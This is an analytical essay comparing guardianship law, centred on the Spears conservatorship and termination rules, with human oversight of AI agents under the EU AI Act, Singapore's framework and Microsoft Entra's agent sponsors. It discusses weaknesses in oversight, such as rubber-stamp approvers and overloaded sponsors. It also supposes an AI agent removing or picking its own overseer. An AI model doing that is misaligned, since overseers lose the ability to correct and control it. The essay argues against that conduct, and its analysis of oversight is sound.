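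The records show that Spears objected to the conservatorship years before the public knew. At a closed hearing in 2014, her court-appointed lawyer, Samuel Ingham, told Judge Reva Goetz that Spears urgently wanted it to end. He said she also wanted to explore removing her father, whom she believed to be drinking. Lawyers for the conservatorship answered that her father had never failed a scheduled alcohol test. He had taken one random test and refused any more, and Goetz agreed that asking for them was inappropriate. She said, "And who is she to be demanding that of anybody?" Goetz would consider ending the conservatorship if Spears established a healthy relationship with a therapist and produced a year of clean drug tests, but she did not guarantee that she would end it.

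In 2016 Spears told the investigator that she was "sick of being taken advantage of" and wanted to get out as soon as possible. The investigator also consulted her doctors and conservators, and concluded that the conservatorship was still in her best interests because of her complex finances, her susceptibility to other people's influence and "intermittent" drug problems. The investigator called for a "pathway to independence", but the conservatorship lasted five more years.

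Spears called off a second Las Vegas residency in early 2019. That spring she told the court, again in a closed hearing, that the conservatorship had forced her into a mental health facility and made her perform with a fever of 104 degrees Fahrenheit. Later that year her father, citing his health, gave up control of her personal life but kept control of her money. Jodi Montgomery, a licensed professional, took over the personal role. In November 2020 Judge Brenda Penny, who had replaced Goetz, refused to suspend him immediately but approved a wealth management firm to serve alongside him.

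In June 2021 Spears told the court in a public speech that the conservatorship was abusive and that she wanted her life back. In July Penny let Spears choose her own lawyer, Mathew Rosengart. In September Penny suspended Spears's father, citing the "toxic environment" his presence created. On 12 November Penny ended the conservatorship at a 30-minute hearing (WHYY, *Britney freed*, 2021). By then neither Spears's parents nor the people managing the conservatorship objected, according to DW's *US judge ends Britney Spears conservatorship* (2021).

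### What changed in 2021

Penny ended the conservatorship without ordering a new evaluation of Spears's mental state. She explained that California law did not require one if nobody asked for it. In June, legal experts had thought the conservatorship was unlikely to end without an evaluation. So the court released Spears without first establishing that she had recovered from whatever had justified the order in 2008 or its continuation in 2016.

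Her ability to work had not changed either, since she had been recording and touring under the conservatorship from its first year. She had wanted to leave since at least 2014. But she had since said so in public, fans and reporters were now watching the court, and she now had a lawyer she had picked herself. That lawyer, Rosengart, made removing her father his first goal, and after her father was suspended, hardly anyone was left who would argue for keeping the conservatorship.

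None of this proves that Spears never needed the conservatorship. Her condition may have improved between 2016 and 2021, and the published records are incomplete. But the outcome of the hearing did not depend on any such improvement. A court could have given the case for ending the conservatorship a proper hearing much earlier.

Spears asked to end the conservatorship through her lawyer in 2014 and through the investigator in 2016, but neither request led to a formal trial of whether she still needed a conservator. One of her father's lawyers, Vivian Thoreen, argued in 2021 that Spears could have asked her lawyer to file a petition to end it at any time, and in 13 years never had. Thoreen was right that no petition existed, but NPR reported that Spears had not known that ending the conservatorship was an option. Under section 1861 of the California Probate Code, she could have filed a petition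 herself, as could a relative, a friend or the conservator. A right to petition is of little use to a ward who does not know that she has to file one.

### Replacing, narrowing and ending

In 2014, Spears made two different requests, one to replace her conservator and one to end the conservatorship. Courts and families often confuse these with each other and with a third option, keeping the guardian but reducing the guardian's powers. The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act is the best attempt to separate the three. The Uniform Law Commission, a nonprofit that drafts laws for states to adopt, approved it in 2017. The Kansas Judicial Council's *Proposed Legislation to enact the Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction* (2024) reprints the act with the drafters' comments.

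Replacement is about the guardian's conduct. The ward, the guardian or anyone interested in the ward's welfare may request it, and a judge may also raise it. The judge can remove a guardian for neglecting the job or for "other good cause", which can exist even if the guardian has done nothing wrong. The act does not require guardians to prove they are fit to continue, so whoever wants a change presumably has to persuade the judge. If the judge agrees, a successor takes over with the same powers. Montgomery's appointment in 2019 was a replacement of this kind, and Spears stayed under the conservatorship for two more years.

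Narrowing a guardianship depends on how much help the ward needs. The same people may ask for it, and the judge must adjust the guardian's powers if they have become excessive. Even if the ward hasn't recovered, she might have found a relative who can explain contracts to her, or a bank account that blocks large withdrawals, and the judge should then return the powers that these make unnecessary. The act does not specify who has to prove what. It also lets a judge expand the guardian's powers if they have become inadequate, so a ward who asks for a review could end up with less control.

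A court deciding whether to end a guardianship considers whether it would have grounds to impose one today. The ward, the guardian or another interested person may ask the court to end it. Under the model act, that person needs only enough evidence to justify ending the guardianship if nobody rebuts that evidence. Anyone who wants to keep the guardianship must then prove that the original test for appointing a guardian is still met. Kansas's drafting committee proposed dropping the initial evidence requirement, so that the ward would never have to prove anything.

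When Wood and Pogach (2018) reviewed state laws in *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights*, most were less generous than the model act. Two states shifted the burden of proof as the act does. Seven required evidence that the case for ending the guardianship was more likely right than not, and eight required clear and convincing evidence. In those eight, a ward could have a somewhat better case than the guardian and still lose.

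California changed its rule after Spears's case. Under the California Probate Code's *Section 1863* (2020), a judge ended a conservatorship on finding that it was "no longer required", and the section did not assign the burden of proof. The current *Probate Code section 1863* requires the judge to end it unless clear and convincing evidence shows that the person still needs a conservator and that nothing less restrictive would do. A judge who finds a continuing need must then consider narrowing the conservator's powers. Under *Probate Code section 1861.5*, a message from the ward is enough to require the court to appoint a lawyer and hold a hearing, unless it has held such a hearing in the past year. Had these rules been in force in 2014, Goetz could hardly have answered Spears with a list of conditions, because her father's side would have had to prove that she still needed a conservator.

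A ward who tries to end her guardianship usually pays the costs herself. The model act entitles her to choose a lawyer and requires the court to award that lawyer a reasonable fee, but the money normally comes from her own estate. The Senate Special Committee on Aging found that in states without such rules, the person seeking restoration of rights usually bears the cost. Wood and Pogach counted twelve states that guaranteed an appointed lawyer for people seeking restoration.

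### Why the ward tends to lose

Spears paid for the lawyers who opposed her as well as her own. One set of her father's lawyers billed $890,000 for about four months, including work on a media strategy to defend the conservatorship. That was more than eight years of her $2,000 weekly allowance. A guardian can therefore keep fighting until the ward's money runs out, while the ward needs someone's approval to spend any of it.

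The model act tries to limit this. The Uniform Law Commission's summary, *The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2017), mentions restrictions on charging fees for opposing a change. A law passed by the Idaho Legislature (2026) is similar. It lets a court pay a guardian for time spent opposing the end of a guardianship only to the extent that the opposition was reasonably necessary to protect the ward. This is better than a complete ban, because a guardian who has good reason to think that a ward's new boyfriend wants her savings should be able to tell a judge so without bearing the cost. But it leaves a lot to the judge, who decides afterward whether the opposition was reasonably necessary.

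A ward can also hardly produce evidence in her favor. Michigan Public (2021) quotes a court filing in which Spears credited the conservatorship with rescuing her from "financial ruin" and letting her regain her position as a "world class entertainer". Her success was therefore an argument for the conservatorship, but missed shows and failed drug tests would have been an argument for it too. Both arguments may be sincere, and the first may even be true, since some people do well because somebody else handles their affairs. But a judge who accepts both cannot find out whether the ward could manage alone.

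A judge could test whether a ward still needs a conservatorship by returning some control to the ward. If Spears had controlled her household spending for six months in 2014, with the rest of the conservatorship unchanged, Goetz would have seen how she managed money, which a year of clean drug tests could not show. Some wards would overspend, but limiting the sum would keep the loss small, and the overspending would be better evidence for keeping the order than anything the court had in 2016.

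The people who know the ward best may depend on the guardianship for their income. James Spears received about $16,000 a month as conservator, plus $2,000 for office rent. The court also approved a 2.95 per cent commission on one tour and 1.5 per cent of the gross revenue from the Las Vegas residency, which would be about $2 million on the reported $138 million. W. Michael Hensley, a probate lawyer not involved in the case, called this combination of roles "fraught with conflict". Business managers and lawyers also earned money from Britney Spears's estate. She told the investigator that she was the one working and "everyone around her is on her payroll".

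This would be a problem even if they were all honest. They saw her every week, so a judge would turn to them to learn whether she could cope, and each had a reason to notice her bad days. Ingham was in an awkward position too, because he had a client for as long as the conservatorship lasted. He did convey her objections in 2014, and in 2020 he complained that her father had paid excessive fees of more than $300,000 to the firm of her business manager at the time. There is no evidence that money influenced Ingham, but by June 2021 he had still not filed a petition to remove her father permanently.

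### How often wards get their rights back

An American Bar Association study, which Wood and Pogach cite, found only 275 terminated guardianships in four states over three years, or about 23 per state each year. Without reliable counts of wards, nobody can turn that into a rate. A low rate could reflect how many wards never recover, but it could also mean that wards who could manage alone had no practical way to ask for termination.

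There are reasons to suspect the latter. The study found that filing a formal petition was "burdensome or impossible" for many wards, according to a passage quoted in the drafters' comments to the model act. The Senate committee reported that some wards do not know they can seek restoration, and that in most states periodic court reviews are sporadic or do not happen. Some states allow a ward's own lawyer to decide that the ward still needs a guardian and to argue that in court. Courts also seem to limit a guardian's powers rarely, at least at the start of a case. In some Indiana courts in 2008, judges granted limited guardianships in fewer than one per cent of cases.

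There is less research on who petitions to end a guardianship. Wood and Pogach report that some guardians oppose restoring the ward's rights, to protect either the ward or their own income, and that others support it or file the petition themselves, but they do not count how often each happens. The guardian's position matters because the ward has a heavy burden when the guardian objects, and the judge has little reason to refuse when the guardian agrees. The National Guardianship Association's standards require guardians to seek to end or limit the order when the ward regains capacity or wants to challenge it. A guardian who follows these standards would do much of what Spears had to do herself in public.

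Wood and Pogach describe a guardianship that outlasted the emergency it was created for. A woman in her thirties in Washington, DC, became too ill to consent to life-saving treatment, so a court appointed a relative to decide for her. She survived and moved to a nursing home. She wanted to leave and seemed able to live outside it, but her guardian would not help her plan a discharge. The guardianship ended only after Pogach, then a lawyer at a disability rights organisation, represented her and won.

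### Review every year, or an end date

The model act requires every guardian to report to the court at least once a year and give an opinion on whether the guardianship should continue. The court must read the report and decide whether it should. If the ward regains an ability between reports, the guardian must tell the court immediately. An informal message from the ward can also trigger a hearing. A judge may not refuse a hearing merely because the claims seem untrue, but the court can decline to hear substantially the same claims again within six months. The Maine Legislature's *Termination or modification of guardianship for adult* contains these hearing rules almost word for word, and Maine also appoints a lawyer for a ward who has none.

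This is a real improvement for a ward who can write a letter. Other wards depend on guardians to report that they are no longer needed and on courts to read those reports, and the guardianship continues if nobody acts. New York's examiners were years behind on reading theirs.

In an exchange of short essays with Cahn and Smith, Cardozo law professor Rebekah Diller proposes that courts either re-evaluate guardianships regularly or issue orders with a limited term. She would also relieve the ward of having to make the case for restoration of rights. A limited-term order expires if no one acts, instead of continuing, so the guardian, who has the records and the money, must go to court to keep it in force.

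Guardianship law already sets time limits for emergencies. Under the model act, an emergency guardian serves for at most 60 days, with one possible extension. But Spears's conservatorship also began as temporary, and that did not keep it short. Judges who approve nearly every first petition may also approve nearly every renewal, particularly when they read on the renewal form that the ward is doing well under the current arrangement.

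Renewals would also take up court time. If New York City's 17,411 guardianships all ran for five years, its dozen or so judges would have about 3,500 renewals a year, or about 280 each. Many would concern people with advanced dementia, who obviously still need a guardian. A sensible version would set the term by diagnosis, perhaps a year for a breakdown or a head injury and much longer for a disease that only gets worse. Courts could then spend their hearings on wards who might recover.

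### The risk of letting people out

Making guardianships easier to end will free some people who then come to harm. For example, a man whose nephew emptied his bank account may ask for his rights back because the nephew told him to. Wood and Pogach accept that a guardian may oppose restoring a ward's rights to protect the ward from exploitation, and the investigator in Spears's case had a similar worry. Naomi Cahn, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in her exchange with Diller that guardianship works in many cases and that its problems come from bad guardians and poor oversight. In her view, a court should fix the supervision before it makes the guardianship easier to end.

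Cahn is right that successful guardianships rarely make the news. But better supervision would not have helped the woman in the nursing home, who complained that she no longer needed any guardian. The objection is also weaker against the model act than against a right to leave on demand, because the act still requires a hearing, normally with the same protections as the original one, and a judge who receives strong evidence of danger must keep the order. If the judge gets it wrong, anyone entitled to petition can do so again, as the California code states explicitly.

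If a guardianship ends too early, a new petition may come only after the nephew has taken the money. Keeping a guardianship too long takes years from the ward that no court can return, and this mistake is harder to discover because she never gets to show how she would have managed on her own. Wood and Pogach give no figures on how people fare after restoration, so it is hard to say which mistake is more common. Where a judge is unsure, ending the guardianship gradually seems better than having to either keep it whole or end it at once. Even Spears did not leave all at once. Montgomery had prepared a care plan with her therapists and doctors, and the accountant who had replaced her father stayed on for a time to put her finances in order.

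### Stopping an AI agent is different from changing its overseer

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent has paid some of them twice because of a fault, and the employee who oversees it has been approving payments without reading them. The company appoints a more careful overseer, which may be right. But the agent keeps the same fault and the same access to the bank account, just as a new guardian inherits the old guardian's powers. The company has to decide separately whether to lower the amount the agent can pay without human approval, or to switch it off.

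Switching the agent off takes no hearing, but it may be hard in practice. Two years after the agent took over paying suppliers, the clerks who used to do it have moved to other jobs, and nobody remembers which supplier insists on a purchase number. An overseer who wants to stop the agent has to explain who will pay the bills the next day. The company could make stopping easier by having people process the invoices for a day every few months. This would be a nuisance, but the overseer would learn whether stopping the agent was a real option.

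Access that expires unless someone renews it would help here for the same reason an end date helps in a guardianship. The employee who wants the agent to keep its access to the bank account should have to justify that, so that a worried colleague doesn't have to justify removing it. If a human has approved every payment, a year without errors could mean that the agent is reliable or that the human caught its mistakes. To find out which, the company could let the agent make small payments alone for a month and then check every one.

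The comparison between an AI agent and a ward fails in one respect, however. A ward must be able to challenge her guardian, because the guardian's power exists for her benefit and she is often the best witness to its misuse. But an overseer's power over an AI agent exists to protect other people. An agent that could remove its overseer, or choose the next one, could end up with whoever approves the most. This could happen even without bad motives, because an overseer who asks questions slows down an agent whose goal is to pay invoices quickly.

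The agent might still have useful information, for example that its overseer approved 400 payments in an hour. It can send that to a manager, who decides what to do. The people who need something like a ward's right to challenge a guardianship are the ones the agent affects, such as a supplier whose invoice it keeps rejecting. That supplier should be able to complain about both the overseer and the agent, and reach someone who can replace the overseer and stop the agent.

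## The EU AI Act's rule that named people must oversee high-risk AI

An agent that wrongly rejects a supplier's invoices does less harm than one that wrongly rejects job applicants or people claiming benefits. For uses like hiring and benefits decisions, the European Union's AI Act requires a human who understands the system and can stop it. The Act came into force in August 2024, but this rule does not apply until December 2027.

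The rule requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to build it so that people can oversee it. The deployer then has to choose those people.

### What the provider and the deployer must do

Article 14 deals with the provider. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the current text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively for as long as it is in use. The provider has to supply it in a form that lets the overseers:

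- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it safely

The provider can build these measures into the system or describe them for the deployer to carry out. They should suit the system's risks and its level of autonomy.

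Awareness of automation bias is much harder to test than a stop button, and it may not help, because a reviewer can understand the bias and still approve three hundred account freezes a day.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to "natural persons" with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26(3), as the European Commission's *Article 26* page shows, leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a split between design and organisation. Both have to work, because an overseer needs training and time to watch the system as well as a way to pause it. The split also gives the provider and the deployer each a reason to blame the other after an accident.

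Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign a person as overseer, so a department or a second AI system cannot fill the role. The deployer also has to know who its overseers are, or it could not show that they are competent. But the article does not require the deployer to publish their names, send them to a regulator or give them to the people whom the system affects. A guardian's name, by contrast, is in a court order. The article also does not limit how many systems one person may oversee, although a regulator could argue that someone overseeing two hundred lacks the support the article requires.

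Article 14(5) is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it, and the system's logs must record who they were. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second person for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can lead to someone losing their liberty.

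Even with the second person, two officers who look separately at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake.

### Most AI agents are outside the rule

The Act does not define "agent", but it regulates AI systems whatever their architecture, and agents meet its definition of an AI system (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*). However, Articles 14 and 26 cover only high-risk systems, and an agent is not necessarily high-risk (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

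A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, such as those on medical devices or lifts. It is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Because the list is based on use, it can include a simple scoring program but leave out a very autonomous agent.

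Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates as high-risk. They classify one that answers customers and processes refunds as high-risk only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions, and one that pays invoices only if it also assesses creditworthiness. For coding agents, which can change and deploy software, they mention other duties but not the high-risk ones.

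The loan-servicing agent that proposes freezing accounts is harder to classify. The Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but it makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. If the agent proposes a freeze because it suspects fraud, the deployer may have no duty under Article 26(2) to assign a human overseer.

A provider can also decide that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that decision and register the system. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so it is unlikely to help the seller of an agent that ranks job applicants.

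Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which an AI agent ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Running a vending machine is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and losses that small don't need European regulation. But writing code is not on the list either, and a coding agent with access to a hospital's live database could do far more damage.

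### When the duties begin

These duties were due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026, postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14 or Article 26(2).

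There are therefore no fines or court rulings yet to show how regulators will interpret "necessary competence" or "effectively overseen". Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had also published no guidance that specifically addressed AI agents.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to Cooley, the provider can also keep supplying units of the same model. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the Act requiring an overseer. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying AI model, which providers do often, counts as a significant change. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed significantly.

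### The Act and the questions guardianship raises

The guardianship cases suggest six questions about any overseer. The Act answers some of them and leaves a good deal to the deployer.

| Question | What the Act provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the overseer? | The deployer (Article 26(2)) | Whether the overseer is independent of the team that uses the system |
| Who checks competence? | The deployer, though a regulator may check later | Any exam, certificate or minimum training |
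| Whom does the overseer report to? | The deployer must report risks and serious incidents to the provider and the regulator (Article 26(5)) | Whether the overseer's warning reaches whoever makes that report |
| Who audits the overseer? | Regulators can investigate, and the deployer keeps logs for at least six months (Article 26(6)) | Any measurement of how well the overseer performs |
| Who may complain? | Anyone, to the regulator (Article 85); people affected can ask the deployer for an explanation (Article 86) | Whether anyone reconsiders the decision itself |
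| How does an overseer get replaced? | No procedure | When to do it, and who can ask for it |

### The deployer chooses, pays and judges its own overseer

Under Article 26(2), a company can appoint the head of recruitment to oversee the recruitment agent, even if that person's bonus depends on filling posts quickly. The guardianship cases involved the same payment conflict, and Article 26 has no rule against it.

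The Act does guard against conflicts of interest elsewhere. Before some high-risk systems go on sale, an outside organisation called a notified body must assess them. Article 31 requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and bars their assessment staff from direct involvement in designing, marketing or using high-risk systems. Article 28 requires the national authorities that approve these bodies to have different people assess an applicant and take the decision. The Act sets no comparable safeguards for overseers, even though they watch the system once it is making decisions about people.

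*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes a leaked draft that let overseers decline to use the system "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The official proposal dropped this protection and stressed the discretion of the company using the system. It mentioned the overseer's competence, training and authority only in its recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding text. The final Act moved those requirements into Article 26(2). Article 14 lets the overseer decide not to use the system in any particular situation, but the Act does not restore the protection from negative consequences.

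Article 87 offers some protection by applying the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report infringements of the Act. These rules should cover an overseer who tells a regulator that the company has ignored Article 26. But an overseer who pauses the recruitment agent for two days because its rejections look odd has not reported an infringement. If a manager responds with a bad appraisal, that overseer would have to rely on employment law.

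In *AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion piece for the technology site The Next Web, McClune (2026) argues that the systems penalise the person who overrides them. She also describes senior staff who lost their jobs to AI and returned as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them, though she gives no figures for how common this is. A contractor whose work can end next month has even more reason than an employee to avoid irritating the client.

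There are good reasons to let deployers choose their overseers. A hospital knows which of its radiologists understand a scanner, and no regulator could pick an overseer for every high-risk system in Europe. Appointment by an outsider doesn't guarantee quality either, since a court appointed April Parks. The more serious gap is that the Act doesn't bar deployers from penalising an overseer for a reasonable decision to stop the system. It could have done so and still let deployers choose.

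### Who would notice bad oversight?

Many deployers may not have thought much about their overseers' competence. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, teams asked for proof of human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether any of them can supervise an AI system.

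*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments with real overseers, which take a lot of resources and have to cover many different settings. A regulator can use a checklist to confirm that an overseer attended a course, but finding out whether that person would spot an unfair rejection on a busy afternoon requires testing them with unfair rejections. Regulators with small budgets will probably start with the checklist.

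The July 2026 amendments also softened the Act's general duty on staff knowledge. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, sufficient "AI literacy" among staff who use AI. They now have to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26(2)'s stricter wording still applies to overseers of high-risk systems.

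Logs should help regulators more than annual accountings helped judges, because the system records events automatically. But outside remote biometric identification, the Act does not expressly require the logs to show who reviewed a decision, and Article 26 does not require the deployer to calculate how often its overseer disagrees with the system. The minimum retention period is also only six months, so a rejected applicant who learns a year later that others had the same experience may find the logs deleted.

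Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's rights before they start using it, and to send the results to the regulator. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, but not an ordinary private employer using an AI agent for recruitment. The assessment must describe human oversight and arrangements for complaints. Because it is written before the system's first decision, it cannot show whether the overseer later did the job.

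The Act also divides responsibility between regulators. The AI Office generally supervises providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, while national authorities supervise most of the companies that use the system. If an employer buys a recruitment agent from a large AI developer, the AI Office would examine the stop button and a national authority would examine the person responsible for pressing it. The Act requires the two regulators to cooperate. American courts and benefit agencies sometimes failed to cooperate over dishonest guardians, even though they had good reason to.

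People affected by a system have more rights than many wards did. The deployer must tell a job applicant that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. If the decision has a serious adverse effect, the applicant can demand an explanation of the system's role. Anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to the regulator without going through the company or its agent, whereas Judith Zbiegniewicz's calls went through her guardian.

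The regulator only has to take a complaint into account in its work, whereas a letter from a ward in Maine can lead to a hearing on that ward's case. The applicant has no right under the Act to learn who the overseer was or to have the overseer reconsider the application. Data protection law may offer a human review when a decision was fully automated, but a company with an overseer may argue that its decisions are not fully automated.

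A deployer whose only overseer resigns presumably breaches Article 26(2) until it assigns another, but outsiders would have no way of knowing that the post was empty. The Act deals much more with stopping the system than with replacing the overseer. The overseer must be able to halt the system, the deployer must suspend it on learning of certain risks, and a regulator can order it off the market. Guardianship courts focus more on replacing the guardian, but the Act's priorities seem right for AI. Still, a regulator that finds a sound system with a useless overseer may need a clearer way to demand a better one.

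### Does the overseer end up with the blame?

Melanie Fink, who teaches European law at Leiden University, has written a chapter on Article 14, and the university's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises her argument. Civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions made with AI but lack the time or understanding to influence them, which she describes as setting the human up for failure. The overseer would then be a moral crumple zone, someone who absorbs blame for the system. Fink also warns that an organisation may use a human's presence as an excuse to weaken its other safeguards.

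She still sees a role for human oversight. She thinks organisations should give people tasks that involve hearing those an algorithm affects, because people are good at this but poor at double-checking whether the algorithm's output is accurate. This suggestion is useful for the recruitment agent. An overseer who reads two hundred rankings may not notice that one is wrong, but the applicant knows that the system missed four years of work experience and could say so in a short phone call, though Article 26 does not require the overseer to take it.

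One reply to Fink is that the law still holds the company responsible. The Act's fines apply to "operators", such as providers and deployers, rather than to the employee who oversees a system. A deployer that breaks Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and medium-sized companies). Regulators can also use the logs to see how the system ran in practice.

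Having a named overseer may not prove that a company complied with Article 14. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person who must approve every decision from one who monitors the system and can intervene. It argues that Article 14 requires the second, and that someone who approves everything without genuine judgment "does not thereby become an overseer". No court has adopted this reading yet, but it fits the word "effectively" in Article 14 well.

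Compensation is less certain. In February 2025, the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims involving AI easier to prove. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that a revised Product Liability Directive remains, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. That helps people harmed by a faulty product, but a recruitment agent that works properly under a careless overseer may not count as one. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought people might be able to rely on the Act's duties in ordinary negligence claims, though this would depend on each country's law.

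The reply to Fink is fairly convincing about fines but weaker about workplace discipline, which managers can impose long before a regulator starts investigating. The logs may even help managers do so, since they record what the overseer approved but not that a manager set a target of three hundred a day. A regulator should therefore ask for the overseer's workload and targets along with the system's logs.

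### Singapore's voluntary framework

In 2026, Singapore published a framework specifically for AI agents. It is voluntary and carries no fines, but it covers agents whether or not their use is on a list like Annex III, including those that write code or pay invoices.

It also deals with two matters that the EU's articles leave to the deployer. It asks companies to choose significant checkpoints at which an agent must wait for human approval. A company might let its agent pay small invoices alone but require approval for a large payment or a change to a supplier's bank details. The reviewer then has fewer requests to read than if a human had to approve everything, and a better chance of reading them properly. But if the company puts the checkpoints in the wrong places, a harmful action can go ahead without review.

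Under the framework, companies should also audit whether their human approvals work. Article 26 doesn't require such audits, and New York would have benefited from requiring them for its court examiners. An EU deployer could adopt both practices now, well before December 2027, and the audit results would be much better evidence of competence than an organisational chart. But the framework is voluntary, so a company that finds its reviewers approve nearly everything can carry on as before without telling anyone.

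## Microsoft's requirement that every AI agent have a human sponsor

The EU's overseer rule does not apply yet and Singapore's framework is voluntary, but many companies already have to name a person for each new AI agent because Microsoft Entra requires it. Entra is a directory that companies use to manage employees' accounts and control what each account can open. In 2026 Microsoft made an extension called Entra Agent ID generally available, which gives AI agents their own accounts.

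Such an account is called an agent identity. A company's other systems use it to identify the agent and control what it may read or change. Previously, an agent often worked through tools that each had their own accounts, which made it harder to tell which agent had done what. Developers create agent identities from a template called a blueprint, and can use one blueprint to create many agents with the same settings.

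Microsoft defines three human roles for an agent, of which only the sponsor is required. An owner is a technical administrator, typically a developer or IT specialist, who maintains the agent's credentials and settings. A sponsor is responsible for the agent's purpose, justifies its access and decides whether the company still needs the agent. A manager is the person the agent reports to in the company hierarchy, who can request access for the agent's user account but cannot change or delete the agent.

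The sponsor is therefore the named overseer. The most useful comparison with guardianship here treats the agent as the ward, because Microsoft is mainly worried about agents that nobody is responsible for.

### What a sponsor can do and see

A sponsor can disable the agent. According to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), a record of a change to Microsoft's documentation, this blocks users from reaching the agent and stops Entra from issuing the tokens it needs to access other systems. A sponsor can also request access on the agent's behalf, change who its sponsors are, and delete it, though others can reverse the deletion. During a security incident, Microsoft expects the sponsor to judge whether the agent's behaviour is normal.

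A sponsor has no power over the agent's credentials or application settings. Since September 2026, the documentation has also made clear that a sponsor cannot switch a disabled agent back on, and it directs the sponsor to an owner or administrator for help (*Agent Owners Sponsors Managers*, 2026). Because owners are optional, only an administrator can restart some agents. The restriction on sponsors sensibly prevents them from restarting an agent that the security team has shut down. It may also make them reluctant to stop an agent when they are unsure, since undoing a mistake means asking someone else.

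If the fault is in the blueprint, stopping one agent won't be enough. An administrator can shut down every agent made from the blueprint by disabling it, so the sponsor needs to know which administrator to call.

Sponsors can see some information about an agent's access and activity in a web portal. To read the sign-in logs, they also need at least the "Reports Reader" role, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. Those logs record when an agent authenticated, and the audit logs record administrative changes. A sponsor could learn from these logs that the agent signed in at two in the morning, but not whether the email it then sent was correct. The accountings in Judith Zbiegniewicz's case had the same limitation.

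### Creating the agent

Suppose a training coordinator at a construction company uses Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, to build an agent that reads personnel records every night and emails workers whose safety certificates are about to expire. Every new agent in Copilot Studio gets an Agent ID, and companies cannot opt out, according to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*. The software consultancy Simform adds that the agent gets this ID before anyone has reviewed or published it.

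If nobody specifies a sponsor when a user creates an agent, Entra makes that user the sponsor. A coordinator who creates an agent may therefore become its sponsor without noticing. Microsoft exempts people with Agent ID administrator roles from this default to avoid overburdening them, but it does not exempt a coordinator who is already busy.

Choosing the creator as sponsor is reasonable at first, since she knows what the agent is for. But she is judging her own work, and nobody has asked whether she is competent. April Parks at least had to ask a court to appoint her, though the court barely looked at the request. If the coordinator's agent were high-risk under the EU's AI Act, naming her as sponsor would show that the company had assigned someone, but not that she had the training and authority Article 26(2) requires.

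An owner or administrator can also name someone else as sponsor, and sponsors can change the list themselves. Microsoft's description includes no requirement that a new sponsor agree to the role or even know what the agent does. So the coordinator could apparently name a colleague who has never used the agent. Guardians usually know they have a ward because they offered to serve, though offering doesn't make them good guardians.

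### How many agents can one person sponsor?

Microsoft allows an agent up to 100 sponsors, including at most five groups, but states no limit on how many agents one person may sponsor. The guardianship researchers' threshold of twenty wards per staff member is probably too strict for agents that book meeting rooms and too lenient for agents that move money.

According to Simform, which cites a Microsoft earnings call, tens of thousands of companies have registered nearly 40 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's wider system for managing agents. That averages 400 or more per company, though a few very large customers may account for much of the total and many of the agents may be unused drafts.

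Simons (2025), head of Microsoft's identity business, told customers in *Surfing the AI Wave* that they would have thousands of agents, maybe millions, so "manual oversight isn't possible". A few lines later he wrote that every agent needs a human sponsor. These statements are compatible if the sponsor makes occasional decisions about an agent while software monitors it. But no one can keep track of four hundred agents, so a sponsor with that many could easily become a moral crumple zone. The power to disable an agent is useful only if something prompts the sponsor to use it.

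Making a group the sponsor spreads the work and ensures the agent still has a sponsor when one person leaves. It also lets each member assume that someone else is paying attention.
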